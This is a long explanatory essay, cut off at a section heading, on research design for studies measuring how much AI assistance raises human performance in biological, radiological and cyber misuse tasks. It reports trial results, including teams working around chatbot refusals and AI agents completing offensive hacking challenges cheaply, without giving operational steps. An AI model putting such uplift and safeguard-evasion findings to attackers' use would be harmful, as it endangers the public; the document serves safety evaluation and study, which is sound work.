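# Construct, Internal and External Validity in Studies of How AI Affects Human Performance

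## What is an uplift study, and how can its conclusions fail?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can do. Researchers usually run it as a randomised controlled trial: they randomly assign participants to work with the system (the AI arm) or without it (the control arm), and set both groups the same tasks. Uplift is the change in performance that access causes, relative to the control arm. Recent studies mostly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and their tasks range from laboratory biology and network intrusion to programming, law and schoolwork. Developers and governments consult the results when they judge whether a model is safe to release. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, warn that a badly designed study can mislead them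 into trusting a dangerous system or needlessly restricting a useful one.

In its neutral sense, "uplift" means the effect of access to AI on people's performance, which can be positive, zero or negative. Because the word suggests improvement, Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer, though they keep it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards by Kelly and colleagues, avoids it as a main label, on the grounds that people who expect improvement will design, analyse and report their studies accordingly. Kelly and colleagues also found that organisations use the word differently. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) used it for help that AI might give to people who intend harm, while OpenAI, which rarely used the word, meant a change in performance from one model version to the next.

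Most testing of AI takes other forms, such as benchmarks and red-teaming. For a benchmark, testers run the model alone on a fixed set of questions and score its answers. They cannot infer from a high score what the model's users will achieve, because users may ask the wrong question, ignore a correct answer, or already know how to find the same thing with a search engine. In red-teaming, people try to draw harmful or forbidden behaviour out of a model. This can reveal failures that no benchmark covers, but without a comparable group working unaided, nobody can tell how much of the red-teamers' success is due to the model.

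### The outcome nobody sees

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) define an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to those same people, at the same time, without it. Both of these 2026 papers draw on their textbook, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. They trace the idea back to David Hume and refer readers to the statistician Donald Rubin for a formal version, known as the potential outcomes framework. In this framework, each participant has two outcomes, Y(1) with AI and Y(0) without, and the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). After random assignment, researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes for each participant.

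An invented example shows what they can still learn. Suppose 100 novices have an afternoon to write a plan for growing a harmless bacterium and extracting a protein from it, and a grader passes or fails each plan. Someone who could see both potential outcomes for everybody might find this:

| Kind of participant | Number | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 15 | pass | pass |
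| Succeeds only with AI | 15 | pass | fail |
| Succeeds only without AI (the AI misleads them) | 5 | fail | pass |
| Fails either way | 65 | fail | fail |

Of the 100 people, 30 would pass if they all had the AI and 20 would pass if none did. The average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, is 30/20, or 1.5.

No researcher ever has that table, but a researcher can randomly assign 50 people to each arm. Because the assignment doesn't depend on anything about the participants, including which row of the table they belong to, each arm contains the same mix of people on average. The success rate in the AI arm then estimates what the rate would have been if everyone had had the AI, and the rate in the control arm estimates what it would have been if nobody had. If the two arms happen to have exactly the same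 mix, 15 of 50 people (30%) pass in the AI arm and 10 of 50 (20%) pass in the control arm, so the researcher recovers the 10-point difference.

The same comparison could have been badly misleading if participants had chosen for themselves whether to use the AI. For example, the 50 who opt for the AI might include all 15 of the people who would pass either way, plus 5 of those whom the AI helps. Twenty of the 50 would then pass, or 40%. Among the 50 who decline the AI, only the 5 whom it would have misled would pass, or 10%. The apparent effect would be 30 points, three times the real one, and the extra 20 points would come entirely from differences between the people who chose the AI and those who declined it.

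Even a perfect trial yields only an average effect. Success rates of 30% with the AI and 20% without it are equally consistent with the AI helping 10 people in 100 and harming none, or helping 30 and harming 20. It also matters whether a study reports the difference between the success rates or their ratio. A rise from 2% to 3% has the same risk ratio as a rise from 20% to 30% but a tenth of the extra successes, and the ratio is undefined if nobody in the control arm succeeds.

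The argument also depends on the assumptions that one participant's assignment doesn't affect another participant's result and that "with AI" means the same thing for everyone who gets it. Paskov and colleagues argue that both assumptions are harder to meet with chatbots than with most treatments, because developers change models without notice and almost anyone can open a chatbot on a phone.

### Where the four types of validity come from

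Psychologists began developing the vocabulary for sorting such problems in the 1950s. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test designers should investigate before publishing a psychological test. Its main innovation was the term "construct validity". *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that people are supposed to have, such as anxiety proneness, and that shows itself only indirectly. Suppose scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. A tester who claims that the test measures anxiety proneness, and doesn't just predict sweating, needs other evidence, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. The tester could check whether the scores also track how tense a student's friends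 think he is, and whether they are unrelated to his career aims. Construct validity becomes an issue whenever testers have no measure of the attribute that they fully trust, which is usually the case in studies of the ability to carry out a biological attack.

In 1957 Donald Campbell, also a psychologist, separated two questions about experiments. Internal validity is whether the treatment made a difference in the specific experiment, and external validity is which populations, settings and variables the effect would generalise to. He recalled much later that he had coined the second term partly because students in the 1950s had come to believe that randomisation took care of everything. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley checked 16 experimental designs against 12 common threats to valid inference. In 1979 Thomas Cook and Campbell added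 construct validity and statistical conclusion validity, making four types.

The 2002 textbook kept all four types of validity and widened two of them. Cook and Campbell had mostly confined construct validity to the names researchers give the treatment and the outcome. Shadish and colleagues extended it to the names given to the people and the setting. They also extended external validity, which had covered variation in people and settings, to variation in treatments and measures as well. They insisted that validity is a property of inferences and never of designs, so "a valid trial" is at best shorthand, because a single trial can support one conclusion well and another hardly at all.

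Campbell and his successors compiled their lists of threats to each type of validity partly by reasoning about what a causal claim requires and partly from criticisms of past experiments. West and Thoemmes (2010), in *Campbell's and Rubin's perspectives on causal inference*, quote Campbell's description of the list as "an accumulation of our field's criticisms of each other's research". Campbell wanted researchers to worry about plausible threats, not every conceivable one.

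### One trial, four ways to be wrong

Statistical conclusion validity is how well the data support a claim about whether an effect exists and how large it is. In the earlier trial, 15 of 50 people passed with AI and 10 of 50 passed without it, and these data support very little. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, is about −7 to +27 percentage points for the difference in pass rates and about 0.75 to 3 for the risk ratio. The trial would not justify a headline saying that AI makes novices 50% more likely to succeed, even though that is the true effect in this invented case.

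Repeating the trial at the same size would not help much. If the true rates are 30% with the AI and 20% without it, a trial with 50 people per arm has only about a one in five chance of reaching the conventional 5% significance level. Researchers would need nearly 300 people per arm to raise that chance to four in five. With 50 per arm, the observed difference must be about 17 percentage points to be significant, so every significant result in the AI's favour overstates the true difference of 10 points.

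Internal validity is how well a study supports the claim that the AI caused the difference it observed. Suppose that 20 control participants who would have failed give up and leave early, and that the analysts count only the people who stayed. The control arm's success rate rises from 20% (10 of 50) to 33% (10 of 30), against 30% in the AI arm, so the AI seems to have done slight harm. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but the dropouts made them different. Control participants would also distort the comparison if they secretly used a chatbot (contamination) or picked up tips from the AI arm (spillover).

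Shadish and colleagues advise asking how any such threat would operate in the case at hand, whether there is reason to think it did, and whether its effect is in the same direction as the result. Critics most easily forget the last question. When weak participants leave the control group early, uplift looks smaller, so their departure could easily explain a null finding but not a positive one.

Now suppose that no one drops out and the trial is large enough that chance hardly matters. The grader passes 30% of the plans in the AI arm and 20% in the control arm, and the AI caused the gap. Then an experienced technician tries the plans at a laboratory bench, and 18% of the plans from each arm work. The grader had rewarded plans that were long, fluent and complete, which chatbots are good at producing. This is a failure of construct validity, which is how well the tasks, scores, treatment and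 control correspond to the things they are meant to represent. The AI raised test scores without improving the ability they were meant to measure. The 2002 definition also covers people, so the same kind of failure occurs when researchers recruit biology undergraduates and describe them in the report as "novice threat actors".

External validity is how well a causal effect found in a study holds for other people, settings, tasks, models and times. Suppose the plans do work at the bench and the 10 points are real. Trained technicians, given the same task, might still pass 80% of the time with or without the AI. The original finding would be correct, but applying it to the technicians would be a mistake. Shadish and colleagues give an example from medicine. In the late 1990s a team in Boston reported that a drug called Endostatin shrank tumours by limiting their blood supply. Other respected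 laboratories could not reproduce the effect, even with drug shipped from Boston, because it depended on conditions the team had not known to write down. They succeeded only after their scientists travelled to Boston and learned how to make, store and handle the drug, and where and how deep to inject it.

### What practitioners report

The best published account of how these problems arise in actual uplift studies is an interview study by Paskov and colleagues, led from RAND, an American research organisation. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 16 people who had run or were running at least one uplift study of a large language model, for 30 to 70 minutes each. They found candidates through a quick literature review and by asking each contact to suggest others, and approached 53 people in all. (They report a participation rate of 32.08%, which would be 17 of 53; 16 of 53 is 30.2%.) Two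 researchers coded every transcript independently.

The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of which examined worst-case misuse by an attacker. Six concerned biology or biological risk. Fifteen were randomised trials with at least one AI arm and one control arm. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, and only three studies had more than 1,000. The median was 110, so the invented trial of 100 people is close to typical in size. Nine of the studies were public at the time and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. Interviewing people is a good way to learn about a field when so much is missing from the literature.

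Paskov and colleagues identified ten recurring challenges in the transcripts. Two authors independently marked which types of validity each challenge threatens, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Challenge | Construct | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question does not match the decision at stake | | | × |
| Tasks and measures cover only some of the relevant pathways | × | | |
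| Choice of control condition | × | | |
| Recruiting the right population | | | × |
| Uneven and changing skill in using AI | | × | × |
| Model or its configuration changes during the study | × | × | |
| Spillover and contamination | | × | |
| Participants' expectations about AI | | × | × |
| Incomplete documentation | | | × |
| Comparing results over time and across models | | | × |

External validity comes up six times, internal validity four times and construct validity three. These totals deserve little weight because they count kinds of difficulty and don't measure how often each one arises or how far it shifts a result. The interviewees were also a narrow group, since 14 of the 16 worked at American institutions, one worked for an AI company, and ten had been involved in only one uplift study. Some of the marks are debatable too. Poor documentation prevents readers from judging how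 general an effect is but doesn't make the effect less general, and Kelly and colleagues put it under a separate, fifth heading of transparency.

The table has no column for statistical conclusion validity. Paskov and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left it out because the difficulties their interviewees raised concerned defining, identifying and generalising causal effects, not statistical estimation. That is a fair reason in a summary of interviews, but we can infer little from it about whether estimation in these studies is sound. Researchers may not mention small samples when asked about challenges peculiar to AI, since small samples are a problem in all kinds of research. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and many would be too small to reliably distinguish a 10-point effect from no effect.

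Kelly and colleagues keep all four types, for a reason similar to the one illustrated by the arithmetic of the invented trial. A study can randomise properly and measure the right thing, but its data may still indicate an effect that does not exist, miss one that does, or give an estimate too imprecise to use. They point to small samples, noisy scoring, and analysts who try several outcomes or subgroups and report the one that showed an effect. Theirs is the better choice for anyone reading uplift results rather than sorting interview themes.

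### Overlaps and trade-offs

Three rows of the table have two marks because the same event can threaten more than one kind of validity. For example, a developer might update the model halfway through a study. If some participants get the old version while others are working with the new one, the AI arm has received two different treatments, which weakens the causal comparison and is an internal validity problem. If everyone moves to the new version on the same day, the comparison may still be valid, but the study now measures the effect of using a changing product for several weeks. A report that attributes the result to one named model then mislabels the treatment, which is a construct validity problem.

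Participants' expectations are harder to classify as a threat to one type of validity. A participant will almost certainly notice that she is talking to a chatbot, so researchers cannot hide the treatment as they would hide a drug behind a placebo, and she may try harder, or less hard, because of what she believes AI can do. Paskov and colleagues treat this as a problem of internal and external validity, while Kelly and colleagues list participants who guess the hypothesis and adjust their effort as a threat to construct validity. Both can be right because they have different conclusions in mind, and the type of failure depends on the conclusion. A researcher who wants to know what the software itself contributes should remove the effect of this change in effort, but one who wants to know what happens when people get access to AI should leave it in, since people outside the laboratory have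 expectations too.

Fixing one weakness often makes another worse. Shadish and colleagues give two standard examples. Randomising tends to strengthen internal validity but somewhat weaken external validity. Recruiting a more varied group of people makes the findings more general, but the added variation makes the estimate less precise. If the researchers in the invented trial gave every participant in the AI arm the same script of prompts, they would know exactly what treatment they had tested, but nobody uses AI that way in ordinary life.

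Uplift studies add trade-offs of their own. Three weeks of work at home would resemble real use far better than an afternoon in a supervised room, but would also give the control arm three weeks to use a chatbot. Paying participants for success brings their motivation closer to that of someone who badly wants the result, but as Paskov and colleagues note, it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat. They conclude that no single design is best and that policy should rest on several studies with different weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues add that, within any one study, strength in one type of validity does not make up for weakness in another, so flawless randomisation cannot fix a test that measures the wrong ability.

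## Do the measured tasks stand for the real threat?

Studies of misuse measure safer substitutes for a real attack, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon and count how many succeed. They measure things such as the quality of a written plan, the number of correct answers to biology questions, or a break-in to a practice computer network. How much we can learn about a real attack from these results depends on what the researchers had to leave out to make the task measurable.

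### From a threat to a score

Researchers usually start from a threat model, which specifies who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. They then choose one pathway from the attacker's intention to the harm, turn parts of it into tasks that participants can safely do, and decide how to score the results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe all of these choices in unusual detail. Their Amazon-led team tested whether an unreleased model helps people plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The 527 participants were not experts. For the biological scenario, for example, they had to have taken at least one relevant university course but could not hold a degree in the field. Some planned with the model and others with only a search engine, and experts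 graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

| Step | What Gupta and colleagues chose | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A lone attacker with a little scientific training, $7,500 and the aim of causing at least 100 casualties (in the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000) | Organised groups, complete beginners, trained scientists, smaller attacks |
| Pathway | A fixed agent and target, then stages from obtaining materials to delivery | The choice of agent and target, and every other route |
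| Task | Write a plan | Carrying out any part of it, and noticing when something has gone wrong |
| Score | Experts' ratings of accuracy, completeness and chance of success | Whether the plan works |

Some of these omissions are deliberate, because graders can compare plans far more easily if every participant has the same agent and target. Others are unavoidable. Nobody will carry out the plans, so the feasibility ratings are, as the team acknowledges, "projective". To ground the ratings in real outcomes, the team compared the experts' estimates with the success rate of known historical attempts. That helps only if the experts' percentages are accurate, and plans they rate at 20% may not work one time in five.

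### What a score misses, and what else moves it

In educational testing, construct underrepresentation means that a score misses part of what it should measure. Scores for written attack plans clearly have this problem, because a participant can copy out a correct laboratory procedure without the manual skill to follow it or the experience to see that a culture has died. The missing skills and experience can matter a great deal. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a working laboratory, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core workflow, against 6.6% of those without.

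Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite fault, in which scores change for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured, as when the grader in the earlier invented trial rewarded fluent writing. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared free-text responses from novices with AI and novices with only the internet. The responses written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and 22 percentage points more likely to contain step-by-step lists, although they were slightly less clear. This did little harm in their study, where most tasks had answers that could be checked against a key. The risk is greater when experts grade attack plans for completeness. Hiding from graders which plans came from the AI arm, as Gupta and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve the problem, because graders still see the length and the lists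 and may even infer from them that a chatbot helped.

A secondary measure in the Amazon study has a cruder version of the same problem. It counts a conversation as technical instruction if any reply from the model contains both an instructional word, such as "procedure" or "steps", and a scientific one, such as "gram" or "kelvin". In each of the four domains, at least 96% of the plans made with the model passed this test. Wrong instructions would contain these words too, so passing is almost no evidence that the model gave useful help.

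Fluent writing probably inflates measured uplift in most planning studies. The effect of leaving out a stage is harder to predict. If AI helps very little with the missing stage, the study will exaggerate the threat. But AI might help most with a stage that no plan covers, such as working out why an experiment failed, and then the study will understate the threat.

### Why one pathway can't clear the others

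One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that misuse studies have to constrain the pathways artificially "in order to be able to study anything at all", and that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Suppose, for example, that an attacker can take route A, with a 2% chance of success, or route B, with a 0.5% chance. Without AI, he would do better to take A. If an AI leaves A unchanged but raises B to 6%, it triples his chance of success, because he can now switch to B. A trial that tested only A would correctly find no uplift on that route but would miss the increase in the attacker's overall chance of success.

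A trial can also overstate the threat. If the AI raises B only to 1.5%, a trial of B will find a risk ratio of 3, but an attacker who knows the odds will still choose A and gain nothing. A trial of route *j* estimates *p*ⱼ(1) − *p*ⱼ(0), the difference that AI makes to the chance of success on that route. The threat depends instead on max *p*(1) − max *p*(0), the difference between the best route with AI and the best route without it. This assumes that the attacker can tell which route is best, and AI may also help with that choice. A study that assigns everyone the same agent and target can't detect that help.

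The value of help at one stage of a route also depends on the attacker's chances at the other stages. If a route has five independent stages and he has a 50% chance of getting through each, he completes the route about 3% of the time. An AI that guaranteed success at one stage would double this to about 6%. But if he has no chance at one of the other stages, the same help leaves his chance of completing the route at zero, however large the effect looks in a trial of the assisted stage alone.

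Gupta and colleagues provide some real evidence that pathways differ. They counted uplift as material if the improvement on some rating was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale. It had to meet both conditions when participants wrote a plan from scratch with the model and also when they used the model to revise a plan they had written without it. Only the radiological scenario passed. The biological scenario showed the least uplift of the four, so if the team had studied only biology, as most earlier studies did, it would have found no material uplift and missed the radiological result. Writing and revising also gave different answers, and in at least one domain the changes went in opposite directions. (The revision results are the weaker of the two, because no group revised its plans without the model. Some of the improvement may simply come from a second day's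 work.)

Even this study covered only one scenario in each domain. Its biological result is evidence about one agent, one target and one kind of attacker planning with one model, and should not be read as a finding about biological weapons in general.

### Attack plans on paper

Two studies published in January 2024 were the first to get wide attention, but both are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested were much weaker than today's. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 teams at RAND played attackers planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot from the summer of 2023. Experts scored each plan for viability on a nine-point scale. According to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company, the teams with chatbots scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference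 that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64).

Experts scored whole plans, which is closer to the real threat than a quiz would be. But the scores also reflected things other than the chatbot's value. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* notes that, as the RAND team itself reported, the method was sensitive to the individuals in each team. With so few teams, one unusually able member could shift the average for a whole condition.

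Safeguards also affected the results, as some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' refusals. Partway through the exercise, the researchers added a team with a lot of experience of language models. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding ordinary teams. This shows that the average result was a poor guide to what a skilled user might achieve. It can't establish that weak prompting alone explains the main result, because this was a single team that wasn't randomly assigned, and its members may have been better planners in other ways.

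OpenAI's trial used individuals instead of teams. According to the linked summary *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, the participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned the members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and graders scored their answers to tasks from different stages of creating a biological threat. Gupta and colleagues wrongly describe this study as having no control group. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) calls this "at most a mild uplift" and says it was not large enough to be conclusive.

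Walsh points out that OpenAI and RAND made opposite design choices. OpenAI used a single scenario, so one or two people could grade 100 sets of answers, but the results apply most directly to that scenario. RAND let its teams decide how to reach their goal, which made the findings more general but required many experts to grade 15 very different plans. On a fixed budget, it is hard to cover the threat broadly and also collect many comparable scores.

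By 2025, planning trials were giving larger effects. Anthropic described one in its May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Novices wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, using either the internet alone or the internet and a Claude model. The average score was 2.53 times the internet-only group's with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections, though they also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

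These ratios compare marks for plans and are easily misread as ratios of success. Suppose a plan needs ten correct steps to work. A plan with four correct steps gets 40% of the marks and one with nine gets 90%, or 2.25 times as many, but both would fail. Anthropic reported of an earlier trial in March 2025 that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. The largest possible ratio also falls as the control group's score rises. Since no plan can score more than 100%, a ratio of 2.53 is only possible if the control group averages below 40%. If these ordinary internet users had averaged 50%, the ratio could not have exceeded 2, however good the AI was.

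I still think the 2025 result is evidence of a real change, because marks for correct steps measure something an attacker needs. But they don't measure how much closer the participants came to a plan that would work.

### Questions with known answers

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, avoided much of the difficulty of grading plans by using problems with known answers. They drew these from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, including virology troubleshooting, molecular biology and coding. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, usually one each. Participants with AI could use several leading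 models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, as did participants without AI.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but their absolute accuracy was still low. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it.

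Those rates also imply that accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. The 4.16 figure differs because it measures the increase in the odds of being right, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Zhang and colleagues label its interval as one for an odds ratio, and the reported rates fit that reading. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%, consistent with the reported figure given the rounding. "4.16 times more accurate" therefore overstates the change in accuracy. An increase of 12 percentage points is still substantial on questions this hard. On several sets, participants had to pick out every true statement in a list and none of the false ones.

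The finding people are most likely to repeat is that novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the corresponding figures were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts outscored novices with AI by 32.5% to 25.3%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the study was designed to give novices ample time. Experts might have closed some of the gap if they had had longer. Experts also have advantages in a laboratory that written questions don't test.

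The models often did better alone than novices did using them. In molecular biology the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice what novices achieved with AI. On LAB-Bench, a more general set of biology questions, they scored 60.5%, against 42.2% for novices with AI. It is therefore doubtful that the novices' scores measure a new ability of their own. Over 80% of participants with AI said that it gave them direct answers to key questions, and those who deferred to it more tended to do better. Much of a participant's score depended on asking the right question and accepting the right reply. That is relevant to misuse, because a correct answer can help an attacker who doesn't understand it. It becomes less relevant once he has to act on the answer, adapt it to his equipment and notice when it is wrong.

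Novices were also bad at knowing when they were right. Participants who reported complete confidence were correct about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. An attacker who confidently follows a wrong answer may lose weeks of work. The accuracy score doesn't reflect this loss, because a wrong answer on a test only forfeits the credit for that question.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, appears to be an exception, since novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on less structured problems. But answers found online could also explain the gap. The researchers stopped collecting data on this exam early because some participants had found questions from it posted in full online. If a few also found the answers, their scores would have risen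 without any gain in ability, which would be another case of construct-irrelevant variance.

The one task set with no gain suggests that measured uplift depends heavily on which part of a pathway participants have to do themselves. On a long virology design problem, participants with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as statistically similar. They had given everyone the main scientific paper behind the task, and they suspect this left participants only to interpret the paper, when AI might have helped them find it. If so, the same problem could have shown substantial uplift had the paper not been provided. Refusals by the models may also have lowered the AI arm's score on this set.

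### Breaking into practice networks

Cybersecurity should be an easier case because attackers do most of their work on computers, so researchers can have participants carry out an actual intrusion against a system built for the purpose. Participants usually do this in a "capture the flag" exercise, where they break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and retrieve a piece of text to prove it. Practitioners still worry about realism. One told Paskov and colleagues that a big challenge for the team was whether its lab environments were realistic enough, and added, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

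The most informative human trial so far is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), which RAND carried out for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three attack chains, each covering an operation from start to finish. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most differences in completion were not statistically significant, and on the harder chains almost everyone failed with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

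Because the researchers also scored the individual steps, they could see where AI made a difference. It helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started, through some mix of basic skills and motivation. A study that recorded only completed attacks would have missed this. Novices who finished a challenge also did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this was not significant either. Half of the AI arm ran into refusals, which slowed people down, so the scores partly measure how persistent participants were when the AI refused to help. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

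RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, programs that can run commands themselves rather than only advise a person. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. This was not an uplift study, since no novices took part. The claim that a novice could do the same is an inference, though a fairly safe one for these challenges. The human participants' failures were evidently poor evidence of what AI could contribute to the same tasks when used as an agent.

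We can be much less certain what the agents' success means for real networks, because nobody was watching the targets for intruders, cutting off their access or repairing the weakness they had used. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that evaluators now need environments with active defenders, which are far more complicated and expensive to build. The practitioners' worry is justified here, but the missing defenders weaken some conclusions more than others. People who can't break into an undefended machine are unlikely to break into a defended one, but success against an undefended machine is much weaker evidence of what would happen against a defended one.

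Practice exercises are harder than real attacks in some other ways. Participants in the RAND trial had eight hours and a set target, while a criminal can spend months looking for an easy victim and can buy tools or stolen passwords. So a real attacker might succeed where the participants failed.

Testing on a real network solves only part of the problem. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compares how well professionals and AI agents found weaknesses in a live organisation's network. That comparison doesn't measure uplift, but it helps show how realistic such studies can get. The professionals had up to 10 hours of active work, while commercial tests usually take one or two weeks. The organisation's IT staff also knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, so the participants didn't face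 a genuine defence.

Public hacking competitions attract more people and last longer, but they lack a controlled comparison. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), researchers gave an AI assistant to competitors who volunteered for the study during a 24-hour contest, and recorded their conversations with it. The recordings can show how people use AI under pressure, but not how they would have done without it. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained the most, which seems to contradict RAND's tentative finding of larger gains among novices. But unless the organisers assigned the agents at random, the teams that used them may have differed from the others to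 begin with.

All of these exercises also concentrate on attack, but AI can help defenders too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) tested AI with 58 people on defensive work. Those working with the AI raised fewer false alarms about phishing emails and missed fewer intrusions. The threat to a real organisation depends on how much AI helps each side, which a trial of attackers alone cannot measure. An exercise with live defenders could measure it if researchers randomised the defenders' access to AI as well.

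Researchers can use records of actual misuse to check whether they are testing the right tasks. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), at Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts for an investigation into how attackers use AI, and matched their activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Researchers could compare the resulting list with the steps in their exercises to see which techniques they never test. The list is incomplete because it can include only attackers who used Anthropic's models and whom Anthropic noticed.

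### What proxy tasks are good for

The strongest reason for using proxy tasks is that testing the real threat is often unacceptable. Gupta and colleagues say that researchers "cannot and must not" let anyone carry out attack plans of the kind they studied. Proxies are also cheap enough to repeat. RAND could give its challenges to new models for a few dollars, and Zhang and colleagues could put the same questions to novices, experts and models and compare their scores directly. Researchers may learn less from a more realistic exercise that they can afford to run only once, with a dozen people.

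Several interviewees wanted to build on this by creating shared libraries of tasks. Organisations could split the cost and compare their results, and scoring each step separately would show progress even when nobody finishes a task. One interviewee suggested asking subject experts and decision-makers, before a study begins, how good a proxy the task is and what each possible result would imply. That would make it harder to dismiss the task as unrealistic after an unwelcome result. Paskov and colleagues also warn that researchers may settle on what is easy to measure and neglect what matters. Shared tasks also become less useful over time, because answers appear online and, as RAND's challenges showed, a test that nearly everyone failed can become easy for AI within months.

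Nobody knows how well proxy scores predict success in the real activity, which is the most serious objection to using them. Even if a proxy is easier than the real activity, as defenders sometimes argue, a lack of uplift on it is reassuring only if it includes the stages where AI would help most. A plan written at a desk may not include them. Researchers could test the link safely by having the same people write a plan for a harmless laboratory procedure and then carry it out. They could see whether people with better plans do better at the bench and, more importantly, whether AI raises both scores by a similar amount. If AI raised the marks for plans but left the laboratory results unchanged, higher marks in a study of attack planning would be weak evidence of greater danger.

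## What changed when novices were tested in a real laboratory?

The largest study of beginners doing laboratory work ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and had them work for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group received some newer models partway through. Participants made things that either worked or didn't, so the researchers avoided much of the guesswork of grading a written attack plan.

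*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes its five tasks as together modelling the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The first task was to practise measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The next three, the core tasks, were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA into a larger molecule (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself. The fifth was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Nobody taught participants how to do the tasks. The instructions stated only a goal, so participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

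Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both arms, so the assessors didn't know which came from people who had AI. Passing depended on measurements, such as a cell count or a DNA sequence, which fluent writing can't improve.

The researchers changed one pass mark after the trial ended, but before they knew which group was which. They cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They couldn't have done this to favour one group, but success at this task now means roughly matching what the trial's own staff could achieve.

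### Finished tasks and partial progress

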